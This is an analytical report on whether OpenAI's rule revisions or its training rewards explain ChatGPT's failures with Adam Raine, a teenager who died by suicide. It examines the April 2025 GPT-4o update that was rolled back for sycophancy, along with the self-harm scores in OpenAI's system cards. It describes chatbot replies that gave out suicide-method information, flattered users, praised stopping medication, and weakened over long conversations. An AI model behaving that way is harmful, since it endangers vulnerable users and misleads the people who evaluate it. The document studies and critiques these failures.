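The published figures don't show when the rise in flags began. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's automated moderation system flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. At two or three a week, December accounts for about a dozen. If there were few flags before December, the average from New Year until Adam's death was about 25 a week. The flags could have climbed steadily to about 50 a week, jumped to 25 a week in early January and stayed there, or surged in late February, as the lawyers' theory predicts. A jump in early January would put the whole change before the revision.

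The number of flags also depends on how much Adam wrote. If "a few dozen" chats a day means 36, that is about 250 a week, while 300 a day is 2,100 a week. If each chat was one message, two or three flags in 250 messages and just over 20 in 2,100 are both about 1%. This comparison is rough, because it compares December's flags with January's volume and takes the lowest reading of "over 20". Still, the share of messages about self-harm may have grown much less than the number of them. Some of the 377 flags may also be false alarms, since fewer than half had a confidence score above 50%.

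A flag shows that a message touched on self-harm, not whether ChatGPT responded well. Hours of use are more relevant to the lawyers' theory because a rule against quitting conversations could increase them, but so could flattery, loneliness or the memory feature.

Counts of how often ChatGPT pointed Adam to help would be more useful. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT did so more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). A Washington Post headline from December 2025, which Currier reposted on a blog, gives 74 suicide warnings. The two numbers may count different things, and neither total can show a trend. The number of referrals per suicidal message each week could show one, and a fall after 12 February would support the lawyers' account.

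### Failures before the February revision

By the lawyers' own account, ChatGPT was giving Adam information about suicide methods by January 2025, so the February revision cannot have started the failure. It could still have made the failure worse, and most of the worst replies came in March and April. But Adam's messages had also changed by then. In December he wrote that a thought was calming, and in March he was describing attempts. Because his messages were so different, the difference in ChatGPT's replies is poor evidence that ChatGPT itself had changed.

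A worsening of Adam's condition could also explain the rising counts, because a person in deeper distress may write more often and more explicitly even to an unchanged chatbot. In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI argues that Adam had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT, and the complaint quotes him telling ChatGPT that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. Those long-standing thoughts do not by themselves explain why his use grew so steeply in early 2025. ChatGPT's replies may also have deepened the distress that brought him back, as the family's lawyers allege, and that would produce the same rise.

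The evidence is also biased by how it was found. Adam's parents searched his devices because he had died, and a record that ends in suicide will often show escalation in its last months. Almost any rule OpenAI revised during the winter would therefore seem to precede that escalation. An investigator would also need to examine the conversations of users in similar distress who survived.

Conversation length is another possible cause. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. Adam's use grew from under an hour to nearly four hours a day, so his conversations may have become long enough for this to happen more often, even without any change in the rules or the rewards. Edelson PC calls this explanation a distraction and says that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. If his chat logs show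 that failures cluster late in conversations, that would support OpenAI's explanation. Failures in opening exchanges would need a different one.

The May 2024 revision is harder to test with Adam's chats because he never used ChatGPT under the 2022 guidelines, so the chats provide no baseline.

Other users' records go back further. Austin Gordon, whose suicide led to another lawsuit against OpenAI, began using ChatGPT in early 2023. 404 Media reports that when he told it in February 2024 that he loved it, it replied "I appreciate you too", and that by 2025 it was replying "I love you too". PolitiFact, citing court documents, reports that Zane Shamblin, a Texas college student, also began using ChatGPT more than a year before Adam died. Gordon's exchanges suggest that ChatGPT became warmer after May 2024, but OpenAI had changed both the rules and the model by 2025, and neither reply concerned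 self-harm.

Dates can also test the training-reward explanation. OpenAI released its faulty GPT-4o update two weeks after Adam's death, so that update cannot have affected him, but earlier training rewards could have. When users complained about the update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, blamed "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" for the model's sycophancy, according to BGR's *ChatGPT GPT-4o Just Got An Upgrade That Everyone Immediately Hated*. That phrase probably includes the 27 March update, which could have affected the replies Adam received in April but came too late to explain the information about methods in January.

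User preferences had influenced ChatGPT's development even before Adam started using it. In its notes for 12 August 2024, OpenAI described an update that users "tend to prefer", but said it could not explain exactly how the replies differed. That update and the first Model Spec both preceded Adam's first conversation, so his record has no baseline for either, and we cannot tell from his chats which mattered more.

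### Publication dates and training dates

These comparisons use the date on a Model Spec as the date ChatGPT's behavior changed, but OpenAI's statements show that the behavior can change before or after that date.

When OpenAI published the first Model Spec, it had not yet used the document in that form. SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that day that the company was still developing techniques for its models to learn from it. GPT-4o launched five days later, so it is very unlikely that OpenAI trained it on the published Spec. OpenAI may still have trained GPT-4o on much of the content, because the Spec drew on documentation already in use. In March 2026 OpenAI described much of its spec-writing as "translation" of existing work into simpler and better-organized text.

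In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that since early 2023 it had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and to shift into "supportive, empathic language". If so, ChatGPT was already meant to respond with sympathy more than a year before the first Model Spec called for it. The Raines' lawyers, however, maintain that the strict refusal rule lasted until May 2024. OpenAI made its statement on the day the Raines sued, which is a reason for caution. It also did not say in the statement when it introduced the instruction never to quit the conversation. Replies from the 2023 models to a few standard self-harm disclosures could settle much of this dispute.

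OpenAI warned in the February 2025 revision that its production models, meaning those in public use, "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". It kept that sentence in the version of 11 April.

When OpenAI announced the February revision in *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it said preliminary tests showed that compliance had improved significantly since its best system of May 2024. The company attributed most of the gain to better training and said that rule changes might account for some of it. Rule changes can raise a compliance score without any change in the model, because more replies pass if the rules move closer to what the model already does. A rising score is therefore weak evidence of when ChatGPT adopted a particular rule.

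OpenAI usually aims to keep the spec up to three months ahead of its models, and its four reasons for gaps between the two would each leave a different pattern on a timeline:

- If training lags behind a revision, behavior changes when a retrained model comes out, some time after the new text.
- If training accidentally contradicts the spec, behavior gets worse at a model update, even if nobody has touched the rules.
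- If training missed a situation, the weakness may be present from the start and appear only when someone uses the model in an unusual way, such as by exchanging hundreds of messages a day about suicide.
- If the model learned the right answers for the wrong reasons, it fails when a conversation stops resembling its training, whatever the date.

A rule revision would change the chatbot's behavior only after a delay for training, but the lawyers treat the publication of the February text as the moment when OpenAI reprogrammed ChatGPT.

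OpenAI has also changed its models before updating the Model Spec. On 3 October 2025, it began releasing a version of GPT-5 Instant that it had trained to recognize distress better and direct people to crisis lines. OpenAI said this work focused on self-harm, psychosis or mania, and emotional reliance on AI. It added guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance to the spec on 27 October, so dating the change by the spec would put it 24 days late. Similarly, OpenAI launched GPT-5, whose safety training used safe completions, in August 2025 and changed the spec's refusal style to match in September.

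### How a delay changes the conclusion

The February revision could have affected Adam for two months, for two weeks or not at all, depending on when and how its content reached GPT-4o.

| How the February rules reached GPT-4o | Date | Replies they could have affected |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, on publication | 12 February | Those in Adam's last two months |
| Next listed update | 27 March | Those in his last two weeks |
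| Training, after a three-month delay | About 12 May | None |
| An update before publication | 20 November or 29 January | Those since the autumn, or since late January |

A delay weakens the lawyers' argument. If the new rules reached GPT-4o only on 27 March, they cannot explain the detailed information that ChatGPT gave Adam on 21 March or its replies to his first reported attempts. If the delay lasted the full three months, OpenAI's revision would have had no effect on him.

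If OpenAI changed its practice before its written rules, the fact that failures began by January would damage the lawyers' case less. OpenAI might have started to apply a looser approach with the November 2024 update and written it down in February. In that case, the January failures would have followed the change. But nothing would have changed for ChatGPT's users on 12 February, so the growth in Adam's use after that date would no longer be evidence about the rules. The lawyers would have to use OpenAI's training records to show when the practice changed.

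A delay matters less for the first Model Spec. A three-month delay would have ended on 8 August 2024, and OpenAI updated GPT-4o on 12 August and 3 September. The sympathetic approach was probably in place when Adam began using ChatGPT, whether it arrived in 2023, with GPT-4o's launch or with one of those updates. The change would fall within his record only if the delay was longer, for example if it came with the November update, shortly before he first disclosed suicidal thoughts. A longer delay is possible, because OpenAI gave the three-month figure in 2026 and may have worked more slowly when the Model Spec was new.

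### What an adequate timing study would need

A study would need many users, because one person's conversations cannot show whether ChatGPT changed or the person did. Enough users discuss suicide with ChatGPT for such a study. OpenAI's estimates imply that about 1.2 million people a week send it messages with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, according to Dawn's *Over a million people every week show 'suicidal intent' on ChatGPT* (2025).

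Suppose a rule change raised the share of conversations with a serious failure from 5% to 8% (invented figures). To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 1,060 randomly chosen conversations from before the change and as many from after it. The two samples together would be less than 0.2% of one week's total. OpenAI could draw them from its logs, subject to its users' privacy, but outsiders cannot.

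The study would have to measure a failure rate. The law firm Edelson PC alleges that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in conversations about mental-health crises after May 2024. It makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning that it believes the claim but lacks direct knowledge. Such a rise, even if it occurred, would not show how ChatGPT handled those conversations.

Researchers can hold the users' side constant by sending the same prompts to every version of the model. The prompts should include long scripted conversations as well as single messages, and researchers should send each one many times because a model's replies vary by chance.

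A study would also need model versions that stay fixed. OpenAI gave outside developers the 27 March update under the name "chatgpt-4o-latest", which always referred to the newest release, so the same test a month later could have reached a different model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT altogether in February 2026. Fixed test prompts also leave out what real users bring, such as months of stored memories, so a study would need real conversations too.

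The last requirement is a comparison group that goes through everything except the rule change. OpenAI could create one by giving a model trained on the new rules to a random half of its users for a month, while the other half kept a model trained in the same way on the old rules. Without such a trial, researchers could compare self-harm with a topic whose rules stayed the same. Suppose failures rise from 6% to 11% on self-harm and from 6% to 9% on the other topic (again invented). The estimated effect of the rule change is the difference between the two increases:

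(11 − 6) − (9 − 6) = 2 percentage points

The calculation assumes that, without the rule change, failures on both topics would have risen equally. A new reward could easily make this false, because a more agreeable model might do much more damage in conversations about despair than in responses to requests for song lyrics. The calculation would then count harm caused by the reward as an effect of the rule change.

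Dates also cannot separate the effects of changes released together. OpenAI explained that it often tests many small training adjustments separately and then combines them into one update. If failures rose when such an update came out, the timing would point to the update but would not show which adjustment was responsible. OpenAI later named some of the adjustments in its April 2025 update.

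## The April 2025 GPT-4o update: a reward change with a known date

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025, two weeks after Adam Raine's death, and completed the release the next day. The update is the most informative event on the timeline because OpenAI withdrew it within days and then publicly explained its changes to the training reward.

In its release notes, OpenAI described a model that was better at technical problems and at choosing what to save to memory, with subtle changes that made it "more proactive". Some users reported that it also praised questionable decisions. Gerken reports in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that one user claimed to have steered a trolley into several animals to save a toaster, and ChatGPT praised the decision. Another user reported that ChatGPT said it was proud of them for stopping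 their medication. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a similar case in which the user also mentioned hearing radio signals through the walls.

Screenshots like these are weak evidence of how often the model behaved this way, since people share the worst replies and some users were trying to provoke them. But OpenAI accepted the criticism and wrote that the model had not only flattered users but also confirmed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

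By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night as a stopgap. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, and it finished about 24 hours later.

### What OpenAI blamed

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. In its fuller post-mortem of 2 May, OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. It believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". User feedback probably amplified the shift, because it can favor agreeable replies.

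OpenAI did not disclose what the primary signal consisted of or how much weight each signal had, but its explanation fits the earlier example of a weighted sum.

ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down rate a single reply to their own message, unlike the contractors who ranked replies for InstructGPT. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. For example, someone who describes a plan may rate the reply by whether it supports the plan. Lambert suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and that this model was too easy to over-optimize, meaning the chatbot could raise its predicted ratings without giving better answers.

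It is less clear how new the signal was. Willison (2025) was surprised that OpenAI appeared to be using thumbs data this way for the first time, after collecting it for a couple of years. But OpenAI said in its first post that it regularly uses thumbs ratings to teach models to apply the Model Spec. *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a Wall Street Journal article syndicated in To Vima, also reports that researchers trained GPT-4o updates on users' choices in millions of head-to-head comparisons. So the April update may have changed the form or weight of user feedback in training rather than introduced it.

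### How the update passed OpenAI's checks

Before a launch, OpenAI puts a candidate model through four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed tests of math, coding, chat performance and personality | "Generally looked good" |
| Expert spot checks | Staff who know the Model Spec well talk to the model | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
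| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, but also answers about suicide and health | Not published |
| Trial on a small share of users (A/B test) | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

None of OpenAI's launch tests tracked sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk for some time, but OpenAI had not explicitly included it in hands-on testing, and some of the experts were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

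The user trial could not fill this gap, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and then judged it partly by the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to win approval through flattery would do well in both training and the trial.

The test results were good but a few experts were uneasy. OpenAI launched the update because of the positive signals from trial users, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to treat personality and honesty problems as reasons to block a launch, even when it cannot measure them precisely.

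Georgetown Law also points to departures from OpenAI's safety teams over the previous year and to a reported cut in testing time that April. These changes might explain why the company missed the fault, but not why training produced it.

### What the New York Times reported

OpenAI says it examines usage patterns in user trials, but it did not publish what they showed for this update. The usage findings come from Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

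They report that engineers created many candidates for the April update, narrowed them to a handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests, and tried those on users. Users preferred the replies of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users in exaggerated language. Three employees recalled that the team set up a chat channel to discuss the problem, but the performance figures took priority.

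The employees' account differs from OpenAI's on what staff recognized before the launch. OpenAI said that some testers had a vague sense that the model was off, and that sycophancy was not an explicit part of their testing. According to the employees, the team discussed sycophancy by name. Both accounts could be true if that discussion took place outside the formal tests, but the employees' account makes the launch harder to excuse.

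OpenAI used the return rate as a selection signal to choose between models it had already trained. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report that training itself rewarded return visits. But if more flattering candidates bring people back more often, a company that picks the candidate with the highest return rate will tend to release a flattering model, even if training never rewarded return visits.

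OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) defends the measure, saying that the company cares less about time spent than about whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Lambert also rejects the idea that OpenAI made the model sycophantic on purpose, and reports that the people who train chatbots' behavior at leading companies are not thinking about retention. But the Times attributes the interest in return rates to the product team under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The trainers may have had no interest in retention while their colleagues used it to help choose the model.

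### What the spec said about flattery

OpenAI's written rules on flattery became slightly stricter shortly before the update. The Model Spec of 12 February 2025 had a section headed "Don't be sycophantic", under which the assistant should offer constructive criticism of the user's work and not change its position just to agree with the user. The 11 April version, which was current when the update came out, kept that section word for word.

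The change was in a related rule on honesty. In February, OpenAI allowed white lies that were "necessary for being a good conversational partner". In April, it banned even white lies meant to make someone feel better, and added that context alone could not override the honesty rule.

Two weeks after this tightening, the model became much more flattering. If the rule change had been driving its behavior, ChatGPT should have flattered people less. The April update is therefore the strongest public evidence from a chatbot in general use that a change in the training signal can alter behavior on its own. It nearly fills one of the hidden cells in the earlier two-by-two table, old rules with a new reward.

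The delay between writing rules and training on them complicates the argument a little. OpenAI may have trained the update on the February text, which still allowed white lies. If GPT-4o had not been trained on that text before, the update could have introduced a looser rule along with the new reward. But the looser rule is unlikely to be the cause. Even in February, OpenAI counted it as a violation to assure a user who had cheated on a girlfriend that she would forgive them, and praising someone for stopping their medication goes much further.

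### The rollback as a reversal test

A doctor who suspects that a drug is causing a rash can stop the drug and see whether the rash clears. This is a reversal design, in which researchers observe behavior before a change, while it is in effect and after undoing it. Another cause might happen to begin at the same time as the change, but it is less likely to also end when the change is undone.

The April update roughly followed this pattern. Complaints began soon after the release, and OpenAI described the restored model as more balanced. The episode lasted less than a week, which is too short for ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users to have changed much in what they wrote. The Raine timeline doesn't rule out a change in the user, because Adam's own condition may have been changing for months.

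But the effect of the reversal is hard to judge. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and has published no score for the model before, during or after the update. Complaints are a poor substitute, since people have less reason to post examples once a company has admitted the fault. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company also adjusted the system prompt for the model that stayed in use. Users went back to the old model with a new prompt, and the prompt may account for some of the improvement.

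OpenAI had better evidence in a smaller incident in June 2025. It withdrew a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content flags. A similar count of flattering replies before the April update, while it was live and after the rollback would have made the case against the update much stronger.

### What else changed in the update

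The rollback removed the whole update at once, so it is evidence that something in the update caused the flattery, but it doesn't show which part. OpenAI lists changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, "among others", and its "early assessment" was that each may have contributed when combined. Those three changes alone allow eight combinations, and ChatGPT's users saw only two of them, one with all three changes and one with none.

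OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Any of them could still have caused the sycophancy, because the tests weren't designed to detect it. The changes might also have caused it only in combination, just as a rule change and a reward change can interact.

The thumbs-based reward is still the most likely main cause. OpenAI has explained how it could produce flattery, but has not explained how fresher data could, and has found only that memory worsens sycophancy in some cases. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that teams examining HH found that training had put too much weight on exchanges users liked, which is a firmer conclusion than OpenAI published. Retraining the model without the thumbs reward, and keeping everything else the same, would test this directly, but neither OpenAI nor the Times describes such a test.

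The system prompt is a more troublesome rival explanation because it is a written instruction, so if it caused the flattery, the episode would be evidence about rules instead of rewards. VentureBeat's *Ex-OpenAI CEO and power users sound alarm over AI sycophancy* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote on 28 April that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Willison (2025) compared leaked copies of the prompt from before and after the first fix. The old one included an instruction to match the user's "vibe", and the new one included an instruction to be direct and avoid sycophantic flattery.

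Willison later added that OpenAI had ruled out the "vibe" instruction as the cause, and that other observers had seen it in the prompt for much longer. The new prompt reduced the problem, but this does not show that the old prompt caused it. OpenAI also believes that system prompts influence a model's replies less than changes in its later training do.

### Whether anyone measured replies about self-harm

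The reports of flattery and bad advice do not show how the April version answered suicidal users. OpenAI tests its models' answers about suicide but has not published a result for this version. The model presumably met OpenAI's safety standard, since the company runs safety checks before a user trial, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the finalists scored well on those checks.

It is unclear whether the suicide tests could block a launch. OpenAI said the tests that can do so mostly cover direct harm by malicious users, which does not describe someone in despair. In July 2025, Georgetown Law still listed the update's results on OpenAI's safety metrics as an open question.

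There is also no known outside measurement of that version's replies about self-harm. OpenAI's moderation system flagged messages, including Adam's, but as far as the Times could establish, the company was not yet searching live conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

The step from sycophancy to self-harm failures is therefore an inference. It is most convincing for replies that endorse suicidal thoughts, because a model that has learned to agree with bad business ideas may also agree with a user's despair. OpenAI acknowledges that the update unintentionally reinforced negative emotions and that such behavior raises mental health concerns. The model also reportedly praised stopping medication, which suggests that its flattery extended to dangerous health decisions.

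The inference is weaker for dangerous information. Users who want it may give refusals a thumbs-down, and training on those ratings could make refusals rarer. A Georgetown Law brief mentions an allegation that ChatGPT supported plans for terrorism. This would suggest that the update weakened its refusals, but the brief gives no details.

The flattery may also not have carried over to conversations about suicide. OpenAI trains its models specifically on self-harm, and that training might hold even when the model flatters people about everything else. Warm replies that people like may also help some of them. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona quoted in To Vima, credits GPT-4o with talking him out of a suicide attempt one night in April, though his account doesn't establish which version he used or what a different one would have done. Experiments that train models on user feedback can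 more directly test the connection between replies people like and harm.

### Whether GPT-4o was already sycophantic

Sam Altman had blamed more than one update for the sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe the restored version, known internally as GG, as sycophantic. They report that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in math, science and coding. To Vima also describes the model as still sycophantic after the rollback.

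Some signs appeared before GG came out on 27 March. During March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. At least some of these emails were probably about an earlier version.

The available measurement comes from August 2025, when OpenAI scored the most recent GPT-4o at 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model at 0.052 on a test of sycophancy (lower is better). OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward when training GPT-5, so the comparison shows that OpenAI could make a less sycophantic model. It does not show that GPT-4o had become more sycophantic since its launch.

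However, the public outcry came only after the April release, which suggests that HH was noticeably worse than GG. The March emails might partly reflect growth in ChatGPT's use. Most of the other evidence is judgments people made after they had learned from the April episode what to look for.

Sources also disagree about which version OpenAI restored. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* names the November 2024 version, while the Times and the Journal name the March one. The March version is more likely, because OpenAI said it had gone back to the previous version, and its notes list no other GPT-4o update between that one and the April update.

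If GG was already sycophantic, the rollback shows only what the April changes added. Any flattery that GPT-4o had learned from user preferences in earlier updates would have been present before the release and after the rollback. GG was also the current version of GPT-4o when Adam died, so when OpenAI withdrew HH, it apparently returned users to the model he had talked to in his last two weeks.

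## OpenAI's own comparisons of model versions

OpenAI published no self-harm score for the April 2025 update, but it has published many for other versions of its models. Most appear in system cards, the reports it releases with new models to describe their safety tests. These scores are more useful than lawsuit excerpts or screenshots because OpenAI can give the same prompts to several snapshots, which are fixed, dated versions of a model. But OpenAI also changes its tests, its graders and the rules the graders apply, and any of these changes can alter a score even when the model stays the same.

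### One model with two scores

According to Edelson PC, the GPT-5 system card of August 2025 reports that GPT-4o scored 100% for "self-harm/instructions" on single prompts but 73.5% on multi-turn tests, which use a conversation of several exchanges. Both scores describe the same model, so the difference comes from the test. If OpenAI had published the first score one year and the second the next, GPT-4o would have seemed to get much worse.

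OpenAI explains in the card that its recent models scored almost perfectly on the older, "standard" test, so it could no longer detect small changes in safety. OpenAI then built a harder set, called Production Benchmarks, from realistic, multi-round conversations. For both sets, an automated grader checks whether the model's output broke OpenAI's policy. A model can therefore pass with a harmless reply even if it never recognized the danger, although the lawyers describe the result as a success rate for "identifying" self-harm instructions.

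The lawyers attribute the 26.5-point drop to the multi-turn format. However, OpenAI also chose harder conversations for the new set, which may explain some of the drop. To measure the effect of length, OpenAI would have to ask the same question at the start of a conversation and again after, say, 50 exchanges. The lawyers have a stronger case when they argue that a perfect score on isolated prompts is poor evidence of safety for someone who talks to ChatGPT for hours.

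The 73.5% score may not apply to the model Adam Raine used, either, because OpenAI took its comparison scores from the latest versions of its live models and published the card four months after his death.

### Weakening over long conversations

In an August 2025 statement about long conversations, OpenAI said ChatGPT might correctly give a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, then break its safeguards "after many messages over a long period of time". Edelson PC calls this explanation a distraction, but also uses it in the complaint as an admission that OpenAI knew about a defect and kept selling the product.

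The two uses are compatible, because a rule against quitting a conversation does more harm if safeguards weaken as the conversation goes on. Comparing failure rates at each conversation length, for models trained before and after the rule, would help separate the rule's effect from the weakening. If both models' safeguards weakened equally fast, the rule would have contributed only by keeping people in the conversation.

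OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares two later snapshots of GPT-5 on long conversations in which users ask for self-harm instructions. The 3 October version was safer than its predecessor, and its safety declined less as the conversations grew longer. Changes to a model can therefore reduce this decline.

OpenAI also estimates that its latest models were over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations, but it does not define reliability. The result is good if 95% is the share of conversations without a failure. If it is instead the share of acceptable replies, and failures are independent, a user would have about an 8% chance of receiving 50 replies without a bad one.

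### The October 2025 update

In the same report, OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations each week that show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. On more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an automated grader scored the October version of GPT-5 as complying with OpenAI's desired behavior 91% of the time, up from 77% for the August version.

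Clinicians also compared the new model with GPT-4o and found 52% fewer undesired answers in a sample of 630. Their judgments are a useful check on the automated grader, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time across the mental-health topics.

OpenAI changed its written rules, its training and its product at around the same time. It described its October additions to the Model Spec as making longstanding goals "more explicit". It trained the model using detailed guides to good and bad replies, and clinicians wrote ideal responses. It also expanded access to crisis lines, sent some sensitive conversations to safer models and added reminders to take breaks. OpenAI estimates that noncompliant replies about self-harm in real use fell by 65% as it introduced the new model and the additional safeguards, so the figure combines the effects of all these changes.

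OpenAI used the same guides, with their new definition of a good reply, both to train the model and to track its performance, so its newest model should be expected to score well. The effect may have been larger on two other topics. Compliance rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that the tests for these topics did not exist when the August version launched, so that version's low scores may partly reflect standards that OpenAI had not yet set for it.

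OpenAI built its tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, which can also exaggerate progress. Suppose two models each fail on a random 10% of prompts, and a tester keeps only the prompts that the older model failed. The older model will score 0% if it repeats its replies, and the newer one will score about 90%, though they are equally safe. OpenAI's selection was less extreme, and the company warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use.

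A further problem became visible in November, when OpenAI released GPT-5.1. The *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reported new scores for the same two snapshots of GPT-5.

| Published in | Test | August snapshot | October snapshot | Reduction in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October report | Difficult self-harm conversations | 77% | 91% | 61% |
| October addendum | Self-harm intent | 87.4% | 93.3% | 47% |
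| October addendum | Self-harm instructions | 80.5% | 89.0% | 44% |
| November addendum | Self-harm intent | 89.3% | 89.3% | 0% |
| November addendum | Self-harm instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 60% |

The improvement on intent disappeared when OpenAI rescored the snapshots. On instructions, rescoring raised both snapshots by 5.3 points, so the October version kept its 8.5-point lead. The update therefore probably made ChatGPT less likely to provide dangerous information, but whether it improved replies to people who expressed suicidal intent is much less certain.

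### Grading models against the Model Spec

Most of these tests check replies against OpenAI's safety policies or its clinical guides. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured adherence to the Model Spec. They identified 225 important clauses and, with help from models such as GPT-5, wrote 596 short conversations to test them. Each conversation has a brief note on what compliance would mean. GPT-5 Thinking reads the spec, the note and the model's reply, and rates the reply from 1 to 7. It does this five times, and the reply passes if the median rating is 6 or 7.

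| Model | Replies that comply with the Model Spec |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| OpenAI o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The Thinking models and o3 reason before they reply, while the Instant models usually answer immediately. Guo and Wolfe report that the newer models handled sensitive and high-risk situations better. GPT-5 Thinking beat GPT-4o by at least 10 points in almost every main section of the spec, and by nearly 30 points in the section on doing the best work.

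These results are weak evidence about suicidal users. With 596 conversations for 225 clauses, each clause gets fewer than three on average. If five of the conversations concerned self-harm, a single reply would move the score on them by 20 points. The conversations are also short and deal with everyday situations, whereas Adam exchanged hundreds of messages a day with ChatGPT. Guo and Wolfe describe the result as a "low-resolution view". They did not weight the clauses by importance, so breaking the self-harm ban lowers a model's score no more than writing three haiku when it should have written one.

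GPT-5 Thinking earned the highest score in a test that it also graded, and it may favor replies that resemble its own. The researchers checked its grading against sample replies that humans had labeled.

They also graded old models against newer rules. Guo and Wolfe acknowledge that this should account for some of the increase, but maintain that the models themselves improved. The scores partly support this. If the new rules explained most of the increase, it should be concentrated in the clauses that changed, but the gap between old and new models was wide across almost all clauses. Separate scores for changed and unchanged clauses would be a better test.

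### Grading against both the old and the new rules

Grading every version's replies against both the old spec and the new one corrects for a changing standard.

A company's old spec requires a crisis line in every reply to a suicidal disclosure. Its new spec requires the reply to acknowledge the user's feelings and makes the crisis line optional. The company tests an old and a new model on the same 100 disclosures.

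| Kind of reply | Old model | New model | Passes under |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm, with a crisis line | 70 | 70 | Both specs |
| Cold, with a crisis line | 20 | 0 | Old spec only |
| Warm, without a crisis line | 0 | 20 | New spec only |
| Cold, without a crisis line | 10 | 10 | Neither |

Grading both models against both specs gives four scores:

| | Old spec | New spec |
|---|---|---|
| **Old model** | 90% | 70% |
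| **New model** | 70% | 90% |

If the company publishes only the right-hand column, its models will seem to have improved by 20 points. A critic who applies the old rules to the same replies will report a 20-point fall. Each model followed its own rules 90% of the time, so the company changed the rules but got no better at making its models follow them.

The dispute over OpenAI's move from refusing to staying in the conversation is similar. The two-spec method would measure how much of a reported change depends on the choice of rules, but it could not answer the clinical question of whether 20 warm replies without a crisis line are better for users than 20 cold replies with one.

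The method also does not show why the replies changed. Raters may have applied the new spec, or the company may have begun rewarding warmth because users liked it, and either could produce the same four scores. Comparing behavior clause by clause might help, because a change that appears only where the spec's wording changed is more likely to come from the rules than one that also appears where the wording stayed the same.

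OpenAI could grade responses against an older version of the Model Spec with fairly little work. Its grader already receives the Model Spec as part of its instructions, so researchers could substitute the older version and revise the notes on compliance. They would need to exclude clauses that exist in only one version, or report them separately.

### Scores from GPT-5.1 to the GPT-6 series

More recent system cards include a harder test of long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes conversations with a simulated user whose messages depend on what the model has just said. The grader checks every reply, while in OpenAI's standard tests it checks only the last. The "dynamic" scores in the table are the share of replies that comply with policy. The first five rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), and the rest from OpenAI's August update,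 *GPT-5.6* (2026). Sol is the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family.

| Model | Standard self-harm test | Dynamic self-harm test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 92.6% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 91.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 94.5% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May update) | 87.5% | 85.2% |
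| GPT-5.5 Instant (June update) | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 93.4% | 90.1% |

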